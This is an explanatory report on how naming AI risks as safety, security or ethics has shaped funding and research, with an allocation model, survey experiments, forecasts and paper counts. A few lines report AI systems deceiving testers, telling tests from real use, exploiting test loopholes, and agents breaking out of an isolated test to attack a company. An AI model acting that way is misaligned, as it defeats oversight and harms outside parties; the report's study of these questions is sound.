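# How risk framing has affected AI safety funding and research: the evidence

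## The claim, the actors and the risk categories

Researchers and officials disagree about whether the names and categories given to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) change which risks receive money and research time or merely follow the evidence. In December 2025, the governments behind the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they had launched a year earlier, dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

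The UK government (2025), which coordinates the network, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. This explanation is equally consistent with a new judgement about the risks and a new preference about wording.

The word "safety" was contested well before then. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause, but they argue that people in the field do not talk as if they accept it. Since the early 2000s, a community has formed around the fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and much of what is now called AI safety comes from it. A separate research tradition, usually called AI ethics, grew out of studies of discrimination by systems already in use, such as face analysis and search engines. Both groups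 do AI safety under the simple definition, but they mostly publish, raise money and argue separately.

### The terms

A risk category is a heading under which people group AI risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments set in motion at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, use the headings malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Other writers cut the field differently. The categories that matter most for money and research are these:

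- Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system on purpose to cause it. Blackmail with AI-generated intimate images is an example, and so is help with CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).
- Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend, for instance by deceiving the people who test it.
- Loss of control means that people become unable to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is one way to get there.
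- Present harms are harms that researchers have already documented in deployed systems: discrimination, privacy loss, misinformation, psychological harm. One hospital algorithm referred too few Black patients for care.
- Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through a whole society, such as its effects on jobs.

The risk categories overlap. Fake intimate images, for example, are both a misuse and a present harm. An official who classes them as misuse will probably hand them to the police, but one who classes them as a present harm might choose an equality regulator.

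Framing is how people name a risk, group it with others and present it as someone's problem, separately from how likely or severe it is. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped those four subjects. They gave editorial reasons: they had consulted widely, they thought careful analysis was most valuable where uncertainty is high, and a United Nations scientific panel could take up the broader concerns. None of these reasons depends on bias or privacy loss having become rarer.

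A risk update, by contrast, is a change in the estimated probability or severity of a harm, caused by new evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This update was modest because the tests removed a reason to be confident that novices would fail but did not show that they would succeed.

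Salience is how prominent a risk is in politics and the press at a given time. It jumped in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released days earlier. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers immediately objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing. The letter did not measure risk, but GPT-4 was some evidence of what AI could do. Salience and new evidence often increase at the same time, which is the main reason their effects are hard to separate.

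An allocation share is the fraction of a total (money, papers, staff or tests) that goes to one risk category. For example, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that the share of papers on AI safety at ten leading AI conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Relabelling means describing work as safety research, or as a different kind of safety research, without changing its content. A share can rise because of new work, relabelling, or both.

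### Who divides the effort

Governments pay for research through grants, and since 2023 several have also set up government AI institutes, state bodies that test advanced models and fund or conduct research on their risks. The UK moved early, with £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce" in 2023. The institutes launched an international network in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the European Commission. Its mission statement describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). An institute's remit is in effect a list of risk categories, and a minister can change that list in a speech. In February 2025, for example, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced in a speech that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

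Foundations and private donors can fund work that a science ministry would hesitate to support. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) studies how donors and volunteers built the AI safety community. One of its examples is the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 the fund supported organisations, research, media projects and individuals, then dissolved when FTX went bankrupt. Such funding also pays for career advice, web forums and prize competitions, which build a profession as well as a research literature. On the other side of the argument, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether AI companies neglect harms from products already on sale.

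Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, divide their effort among risks mainly through their own rules and staff. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents that describe how they will manage risk as their models improve. The company names a capability that would be dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards. Silva and Oduro observe that the documents converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination, so no test result on discrimination would oblige those companies to act under these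 rules. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, Nvidia's document, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers harm in ordinary use.

Company vocabulary also changed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public texts, found that the word "safety" was rare and used in a technical sense in 2016–2018. Its use spiked five-fold in 2023–2024, and by then it mostly appeared with words about risk, governance and committees. Word counts alone don't show how many people at OpenAI worked on what.

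Academic researchers choose their own subjects, but within limits that governments, foundations and companies set. Governments and foundations fund many of them. Companies own the models, and Strauss and colleagues describe academic partnerships in which the company must approve publication. Conference reviewers then decide which results are accepted. People also move between all four groups, and Ahmed and colleagues found members of the AI safety community spread through technology firms, universities and policy organisations. If a foundation, a ministry and a laboratory all turn to the same risk in the same year, they may have reached separate judgements or been talking to the same few people.

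### Four rival explanations

According to the distraction explanation, talk of human extinction drew attention and money away from present harms. Its usual proponents make rather different claims. Ahmed and colleagues describe how donors funded a community that produced forecasts and research, news media began to cover extinction regularly, and policymakers in Europe and America turned to the community for solutions. Their account does not establish whether anyone who worked on discrimination lost a grant. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, come closer to the distraction explanation. They wrote that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They asked for a sociotechnical approach, which studies the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself,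 and they thought it necessary for future dangers too.

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, make the harshest claims about motive. Their acronym covers a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as broadly competent as a person) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and they argue that the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Silva and Oduro make the displacement claim outright, arguing that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics through "political and monetary influence".

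A supporter of the shift can accept nearly all of this history and still think the outcome was right. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that he considered the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. If he is correct, effort moved towards the larger danger. Work on present harms may have shrunk, or it may have grown more slowly than it would have without the extinction debate, and no one can observe how fast it would have grown.

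According to the security explanation, the language of national security displaced a wider idea of safety. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, distinguishes the two terms. Safety covers harm in general, including from machines that fail, while security usually implies an attacker. An institute that thinks in terms of security will therefore look for harms caused by attackers, and the Center feared that this would leave out AI systems that malfunction in power grids or on the battlefield.

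In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the policy research group the AI Now Institute, are concerned with a different loss, that of society's say in how much risk to accept. Engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft work to thresholds of acceptable risk. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and held that in a democracy technical experts measure the risk and society decides how much to accept. No such threshold exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own thresholds, which they justify by an arms race with China. They count "existential" risk among the pretexts. On this point, the distraction and security explanations blame the same party.

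The other evidence for the security explanation is mostly about wording. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the large AI companies' submissions to the US government on its planned AI Action Plan to show how thoroughly they had adopted the vocabulary of national security. The summit series that began at Bletchley changed its title from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and then "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) lists these changes alongside those at the UK and US institutes, and finds that they share a direction but that each has a separate cause. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK institute, denied that anything had been displaced there, saying its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). If so, the institute's new name describes work it was already doing.

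Decision-makers tend to prefer the capability explanation, that effort followed what models became able to do. Kyle (2025), defending the institute's new name in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, cited "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Bengio and colleagues give this some independent support, reporting growing evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks, in addition to the biological-weapons tests. The capability explanation accounts much better for why some categories gained effort than for why others lost their place, since better models do not make bias less common. Kyle gave an administrative reason for the change on bias, saying that other programmes in his department deal with it.

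The last explanation is convenience, which combines commercial interest with ease of measurement, though either could operate without the other. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to investigate, or not to publish, anything that could hurt a product's sales or its treatment by regulators. Research on a model before release carries less of that risk than research on how the product affects its users. They also note that company reports of harm focus almost entirely on malicious users and omit profit-driven uses that may do equal damage. Ease of measurement matters because researchers do work they can score automatically. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and that about 1% of safety papers study people, compared with roughly 10% of ethics papers. These figures are consistent with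 that idea but don't prove it, because some safety questions are about a model's internals. Commercial interest should affect company research much more than university research, whereas ease of measurement should affect both.

### What the records contain

Grant databases and budgets record sums and recipients. Conference proceedings and company websites list papers, which analysts sort by topic, usually from the title and abstract alone. Test reports from developers and government institutes record which dangers testers checked for before a release, and surveys record how experts rank the risks. Much of the scholarship on framing relies instead on the many speeches, letters and policy submissions about AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev, for instance, compare manifesto-style texts by people who fear extinction, people who want faster AI development, and critics of present harms. Such work is good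 evidence of how people talk about AI but only weak evidence of how funding was allocated.

The counts depend on how each study defines safety. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition, close to the one in company risk documents, and classified general reliability research separately. Strauss and colleagues counted safety and reliability together, so the two studies' totals cannot be compared directly. Companies also keep a growing share of their findings internal, so a fall in published work on a harm may only mean that they are publishing less of their research on it.

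None of these records contains the reason for a decision. Kyle's letter comes as close as any, but it is a public justification, written ten days after the announcement to an MP whose committee scrutinises his department. Anyone asking why effort moved has to infer the reason from what changed first, whether the evidence was new at the time, and whether risks with similar evidence but different names fared differently.

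## How to tell a change of framing from a change in estimated risk

Even a crude model of how funders divide money shows why a category's share isn't enough to determine what caused that share, and what outside information would narrow the possible causes.

### A model of allocation shares

Suppose a funder divides a budget between two risk categories, A and B, and gives each one a weight:

weight = estimated risk × tractability × salience

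Estimated risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, as the funder judges them. Tractability is how much a given amount of money or work would reduce the harm, and salience is the risk's public prominence. A's allocation share is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Framing has no number of its own, but a new name or grouping mostly changes salience, although a vivid description may also raise a funder's estimate of the risk.

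If all six numbers are 1, each category gets 50%. If new evidence then doubles the estimated risk of A, A's weight becomes 2 out of a total of 3, and the split becomes 67/33. If instead politicians and journalists talk about A twice as much without new evidence, the salience of A doubles and the split is again 67/33. An analyst who has only the funder's accounts cannot tell these cases apart. More years of accounts would not help, because changes in salience can produce any path of shares that changes in risk can.

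The analyst therefore needs a risk estimate from people outside the funder. Suppose independent forecasters raised their estimate for A by 20% over the same period and left B's unchanged. If funding followed estimated risk alone, A's share would be 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or 54.5%. Its actual share is 66.7%, so about 12 percentage points remain to be explained. A went from receiving as much as B to receiving twice as much, and the forecasts account for a factor of 1.2 in that doubling. Something else accounts for the remaining factor of 1.67.

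This calculation assumes that the funder splits money in proportion to the weights. Some donors instead try to put each extra pound where it does most good, and their shares will respond much more sharply to a small change. If the ratio of A's money to B's followed the ratio of the weights raised to the power 3.8, the 20% rise in risk would produce the whole 67/33 split. The same funder's reactions to earlier changes in risk help show how sharply its shares respond.

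Shares also don't show how total funding changed. If the budget grew from £100 million to £300 million during the shift, B's money doubled from £50 million to £100 million while its share fell from a half to a third. This budget could be used to argue either that B lost out or that it did well.

### Why the remainder is not automatically framing

It is tempting to call the unexplained 12 points "framing", but at least four other things could account for them.

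Tractability may have changed. If someone invents a cheap automatic test for A, work on A becomes more productive even though the danger is the same. The model also omits neglectedness, meaning how little other people already spend on a problem. A donor who considers it may move into A because nobody else is funding it, or leave B because a government has started funding it. Commercial interest may steer a company's research. A funder can also only pay people who are able to do the work, and training a researcher takes years, so a share may rise now because of scholarships someone else funded years ago.

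In the worked example, a 67% rise in salience, 29% rises in each of salience and tractability, or a new supply of trained staff alone could have produced the same result.

### Five tests

Five tests help to choose between these causes.

1. Timing. If evidence moved the effort, the evidence came first, and the effort followed at a speed that this kind of funder can manage. A minister can rename an institute in a speech, while a grant programme needs a call for proposals and a round of review. Effort that moved before the evidence appeared was not a response to it.
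2. A change of name with no new evidence. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. If a ministry renames a programme while nobody's estimate of the risk has moved, and the grants then shift, the name or the politics behind it is the likely cause. If the grants stay as they were, the change was only in the words.
3. The same public evidence in different countries. Published papers and test reports cross borders within days, so published evidence cannot explain why two governments reading the same reports fund different categories. Secret intelligence, local industry and law still could.
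4. Changes of label against changes of content. The comparison here is between what people did before and after the change: which models they tested, with which methods and which staff. Ian Hogarth's claim that the UK institute had always focused on security is checkable in this way.
5. The funder's reasons as written beforehand. Strategy papers, calls for proposals and board minutes count if they predate the decision. Peter Kyle's letter about the UK institute does not, because it came after the announcement.

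Each test can mislead. An early move counts against the evidence explanation, but it does not prove that framing was responsible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly and evidence about its risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. A funder who moves first may have weighed this and chosen caution. The renaming test is hard to apply in practice because AI models improve so often that anyone defending a new name can nearly always point to something new.

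The country test only works if the categories mean the same thing in each country. Guo and Zhang (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They took official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appear within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely tied to "stability". They conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same vocabulary. That is a strong conclusion to draw from word distances, especially as the American texts span a change of president, but the findings are a good reason to compare what countries test and pay for rather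 than the terms they use.

Reasons written before a decision must also be specific enough to rule out some choices. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley in November 2023 emphasised risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse and problems of control, but it also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy under this mandate and then dropped them under the same mandate, so the declaration can't explain either choice. Company rules are more useful here because anyone can check a decision to add safeguards against a threshold published earlier, though this doesn't show why the company chose that threshold.

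### Framing events and evidence events, 2022–2026

The timing test needs dates. The events in the first list changed mainly how people named, grouped or presented AI risks:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
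- June 2023: the editors of *Nature* replied with an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" and attend to present risks.
- November 2023: the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- February 2025: the summit series met in Paris under the title "Action", and the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute.
- December 2025: the international network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name.
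- February 2026: the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to emerging risks.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the company's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

Those in the second list changed what people knew about the capabilities or harms of AI:

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4.
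- During 2025: several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, and company security teams found state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks.
- By February 2026: models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, as Bengio and colleagues report.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

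The events on the two lists fall closest together in 2023. GPT-4 and the pause letter came out in the same month, and *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs risks, notes that the question of extinction had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the Bletchley summit. Almost any rise in safety work in late 2023 or 2024 follows events on both lists, so dates alone cannot show what caused it.

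The same difficulty arises with September 2026. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes anxiety reaching "new highs" in the week of Coxon's resignation, while SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, dates the start of the louder debate to the July attack. A foundation that announces new funding for work on loss of control in the winter of 2026 could cite either event.

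The two renamings of 2025 are better examples. No single item in the second list explains why either happened when it did, although evidence about biology and cyberattacks accumulated throughout that year.

### Experiments on the public

Randomised experiments can separate framing from evidence directly, because the researcher controls who reads what. The best evidence of this kind is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

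The study randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits, each through five headlines with short lead texts. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups differed in content and not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction explanation holds for individuals, people who read about existential risks should rate immediate harms lower.

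Existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, though the Study 3 increase was no longer significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. Every group in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

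In one contrary result, Study 2 found that existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (P = 0.051). Study 3 found a rise of 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Its published P value implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as Study 2's. But Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated all the statements, whereas in Study 2 each person rated one from each category. The fall in Study 2 was probably chance, though a real effect among British readers remains possible.

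The question about capability also asked how likely AI was "to cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which mixes whether AI will cause a harm with whether it could. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and separated likelihood from impact in the later studies.

Later responses have mostly been commentary. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, concluded from the result that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

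The closest thing to new data is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that extinction messages have not produced sustained mobilisation. They studied which messages move people, so their work does not replicate Hoes and Gilardi's, but they agree that the public does not put extinction first.

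### Why this does not settle how funders behave

Hoes and Gilardi trace the distraction claim partly to an older fear that misguided worries about AI would "divert resources in unproductive directions". A funder with a fixed budget who gives more to one category must give less to another, but a survey participant can raise every rating at once, as participants in Study 1 did for both kinds of harm. The experiments therefore test a version of the claim in which rating one harm higher doesn't require rating another lower. In the model's terms, they show that salience can rise for one category without falling for the other, though the other category's share still shrinks.

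Participants also had less exposure than funders. They read five headlines once, while funders spent 2023 in meetings about extinction with colleagues, ministers and company heads. Funders also decided which specialists to hire and which subjects to leave out of a call for proposals. An official could be as worried about discrimination as before and still have no staff assigned to it.

Results also do not transfer reliably from one population to another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares surveys that used the wording of the May 2023 extinction statement. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The surveys also differed in year and setting, but a gap of about 30 points is a reason not to assume that grant officers react the way online volunteers do.

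*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Comparing them can show that opinions changed, but there is no control group, and local officials rarely fund AI research. A direct test would ask grant officers to divide a fixed sum among a set of proposals, and randomly vary whether each proposal's summary called the work "safety", "security" or "ethics".

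The experiments suggest that extinction stories do not make people care less about bias, at least among the general public. This weakens one route by which framing might influence funders, in which politicians respond to a change in voters' concerns.

### Forecasts as an outside measure of risk

The model needs risk estimates for each category and year from people who do not control the budget. Two series come closest to meeting this need. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the method). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The results of the December 2024 survey came out in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, gives the main figures.

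The other series is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts every few months from the same AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026.

| Risk | Respondents and date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
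| Human extinction or similarly permanent loss of power | AI researchers, 2023 and December 2024 | Median 5%, then 10% | Portfolio |
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | AI researchers, December 2024 | 83% saw cause for substantial or extreme concern | Portfolio |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals | AI researchers, December 2024 | 46% saw cause for substantial or extreme concern | Portfolio |
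| AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | LEAP experts, mid-2026 | Median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | LEAP experts, mid-2026 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | LEAP experts, mid-2026 | Median $46 billion if progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

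The extinction surveys support anything from no shift to the entire shift, depending on which statistic is used. The median estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024, and the model predicts the whole 67/33 split from a doubling of risk. But researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest number of people raise their answers. Another measure is the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, in the peer-reviewed account of the 2023 survey, report that this share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording. In December 2024 it was 51% across the three versions of the question. By this measure, the risk estimate rose by between nothing and a third, and the model predicts a split between 50/50 and 57/43.

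Wording also affects the survey's timeline forecasts. In December 2024 the researchers' median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that respondents are unusually optimistic about the field.

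The rows also use different units. Extinction is measured as a probability, deepfakes by level of concern, and cybercrime in money, so dividing one by another can't give the relative risks that the model requires. Forecasters prefer outcomes they can later count. The main findings of LEAP's ninth wave cover deaths, dollars, forms of government and restrictions on model releases, but not discrimination or privacy. The distraction explanation is about present harms, which have the weakest outside measure.

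LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress show how funding shares can shift for a reason unrelated to framing. The experts' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress (5% versus 1%), but expected cybercrime losses are only about 1.5 times as high. Under the model, a funder who divided money equally between the two risks, and then became convinced that progress would be rapid rather than slow, would move to about 77% for catastrophe and 23% for cybercrime, with salience unchanged.

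Combining these conditional forecasts into one number would require the probability of rapid progress, which the panel's best-known figure does not measure. According to a correction to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. The original wording had presented this prediction about panelists' answers as a plain probability.

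Survey timing and sampling also make the two kinds of change hard to tell apart. AI Impacts' figures were more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they predate every 2026 event in the lists above, but they made news during the September debate. Only 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Public statements by such researchers do not correct for this. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. But according to SMARTmania, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that safety staff are overrepresented.

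The hardest problem is that news coverage may influence experts' own risk estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their top concerns but twentieth by severity, and suggests that salience may explain part of the gap. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% preferred a slower pace. The questions and samples differ, and the researchers may have learned something about the risk from the summer's incidents or may have been reacting to the coverage. If headlines caused part of the 20% rise in the worked example, the 54.5% prediction wrongly counts that part as a response to evidence,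 and the true remainder is larger than 12 points.

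## How relabelling inflates counts of safety research

Comparing safety effort with risk requires an outside estimate of the risk and the share of effort that goes to safety. For research, that share usually comes from counting papers, so someone has to decide which papers are about safety.

### How a count is made

To count safety research, an analyst chooses which papers to search, how to find candidates among them, how central safety must be for a paper to count, and how to check the result. Relabelling, which changes how work is described but not its content, can affect every step.

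The share of papers counted as safety research depends on which papers a study includes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together, using all 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025, including workshops and demonstrations. Silva and Oduro used 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences. Workshops often take up fashionable subjects sooner than main tracks do, so counts that include them may show new vocabulary earlier. Strauss and colleagues searched only generative AI papers with an author at one of five companies or six American universities. Their 1,178 safety and reliability papers are 12.5% of that pool, which isn't comparable with a share of all papers.

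Keyword searches are the easiest way to find candidate papers. Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety terms from surveys of the field. The list includes "reward hacking" and "loss of control", but also "testing" and "validation", which appear in every branch of machine learning. On 225 hand-labelled papers, the list matched 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%. They therefore used a language model to check the title and abstract of every paper that matched a safety or ethics term. This cut 11,831 candidates to 6,442, so keywords alone would have nearly doubled the count.

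Silva and Oduro had a language model sort every paper by a written definition instead of using keywords, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images as well as giving an AI system the right aims. This is a better method, but the model still reads only titles and abstracts, which authors write with an audience in mind.

Many papers mention safety only in passing. Silva and Oduro had the model score how central safety was to each paper and dropped those in which it was a side note, which left 2,182 of 3,172 candidates. Safety research grew with or without this rule, but the rule affects the growth even more than the level. Excluding the side-note papers lowers the share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year, which Silva and Oduro take as a sign that the trend is not an artefact. But the share without those papers rose 13-fold, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Adding 1.5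 to 2 points to both figures gives a share that rose only about three and a half to four times.

To check their labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second language model from a different developer on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the first screening and on 85% when judging whether safety was central. Most papers passed the centrality test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa for that test, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.46.

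One of the two authors then settled the disagreements by hand, siding with the original labels in 29 of 34 cases about centrality but only 12 of 30 about the first screening. All 18 errors in the first screening were papers the study had wrongly kept, such as papers on "bias" in the statistical sense. Nobody reviewed the papers to which both models gave the same label, so errors made by both models would go unnoticed.

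Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators on 120 decisions. This is exactly 111 divided by 120, so it is probably the raw agreement rate, not corrected for chance.

### Why the figures for 2025 differ by a factor of two

Silva and Oduro's 6.4% for 2025 is about half the share in another recent count. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI researchers neglect chatbot addiction and the loss of skills from relying on chatbots. As part of that argument, they searched titles and abstracts at leading conferences and counted over 2,000 safety papers, about 12% of the total. They had too many papers to check the search by hand, and they say the general trend matters more to them than the precise numbers.

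| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Main tracks of ten conferences, 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Three machine-learning conferences and the main language-technology ones, 2025 | Any match with words for risk or harm, including toxicity, unfairness and factual error | About 12% |
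| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | Reducing harm or improving reliability, before or after release | 12.5% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Everything at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Alignment, robustness, interpretability and catastrophic risk | 2.8% |

The choice of conferences explains little of the gap between the two 2025 figures. Silva and Oduro included three ethics conferences that Chalkidis and Søgaard left out of their main count, but without those three their figure is still 6.4%. Chalkidis and Søgaard also left out AAAI, a general AI conference with 3,182 main-track papers in 2025. Even if AAAI had published no safety papers, removing it would raise Silva and Oduro's figure only to 7.6%.

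Most of the difference comes from how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro put papers on discrimination and other social harms in a separate ethics class. Adding that class to safety brings the combined share at the seven machine-learning and language conferences to 10.6%. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to false matches and to work on factual errors, which they class as reliability.

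The two sets of papers would still differ. Keyword lists miss papers as well as including too many. Privacy makes up 23% of Silva and Oduro's ethics class but is missing from Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords. At FAccT, a conference devoted to fairness and accountability, their list classed only about 15% of papers as safety.

Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers, which they matched by title. The two studies mostly agreed on ethics, and Silva and Oduro classed 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers the same way. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's screening classed only 27% as safety, with 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety words in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, which keeps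 a system close to the data it learned from.

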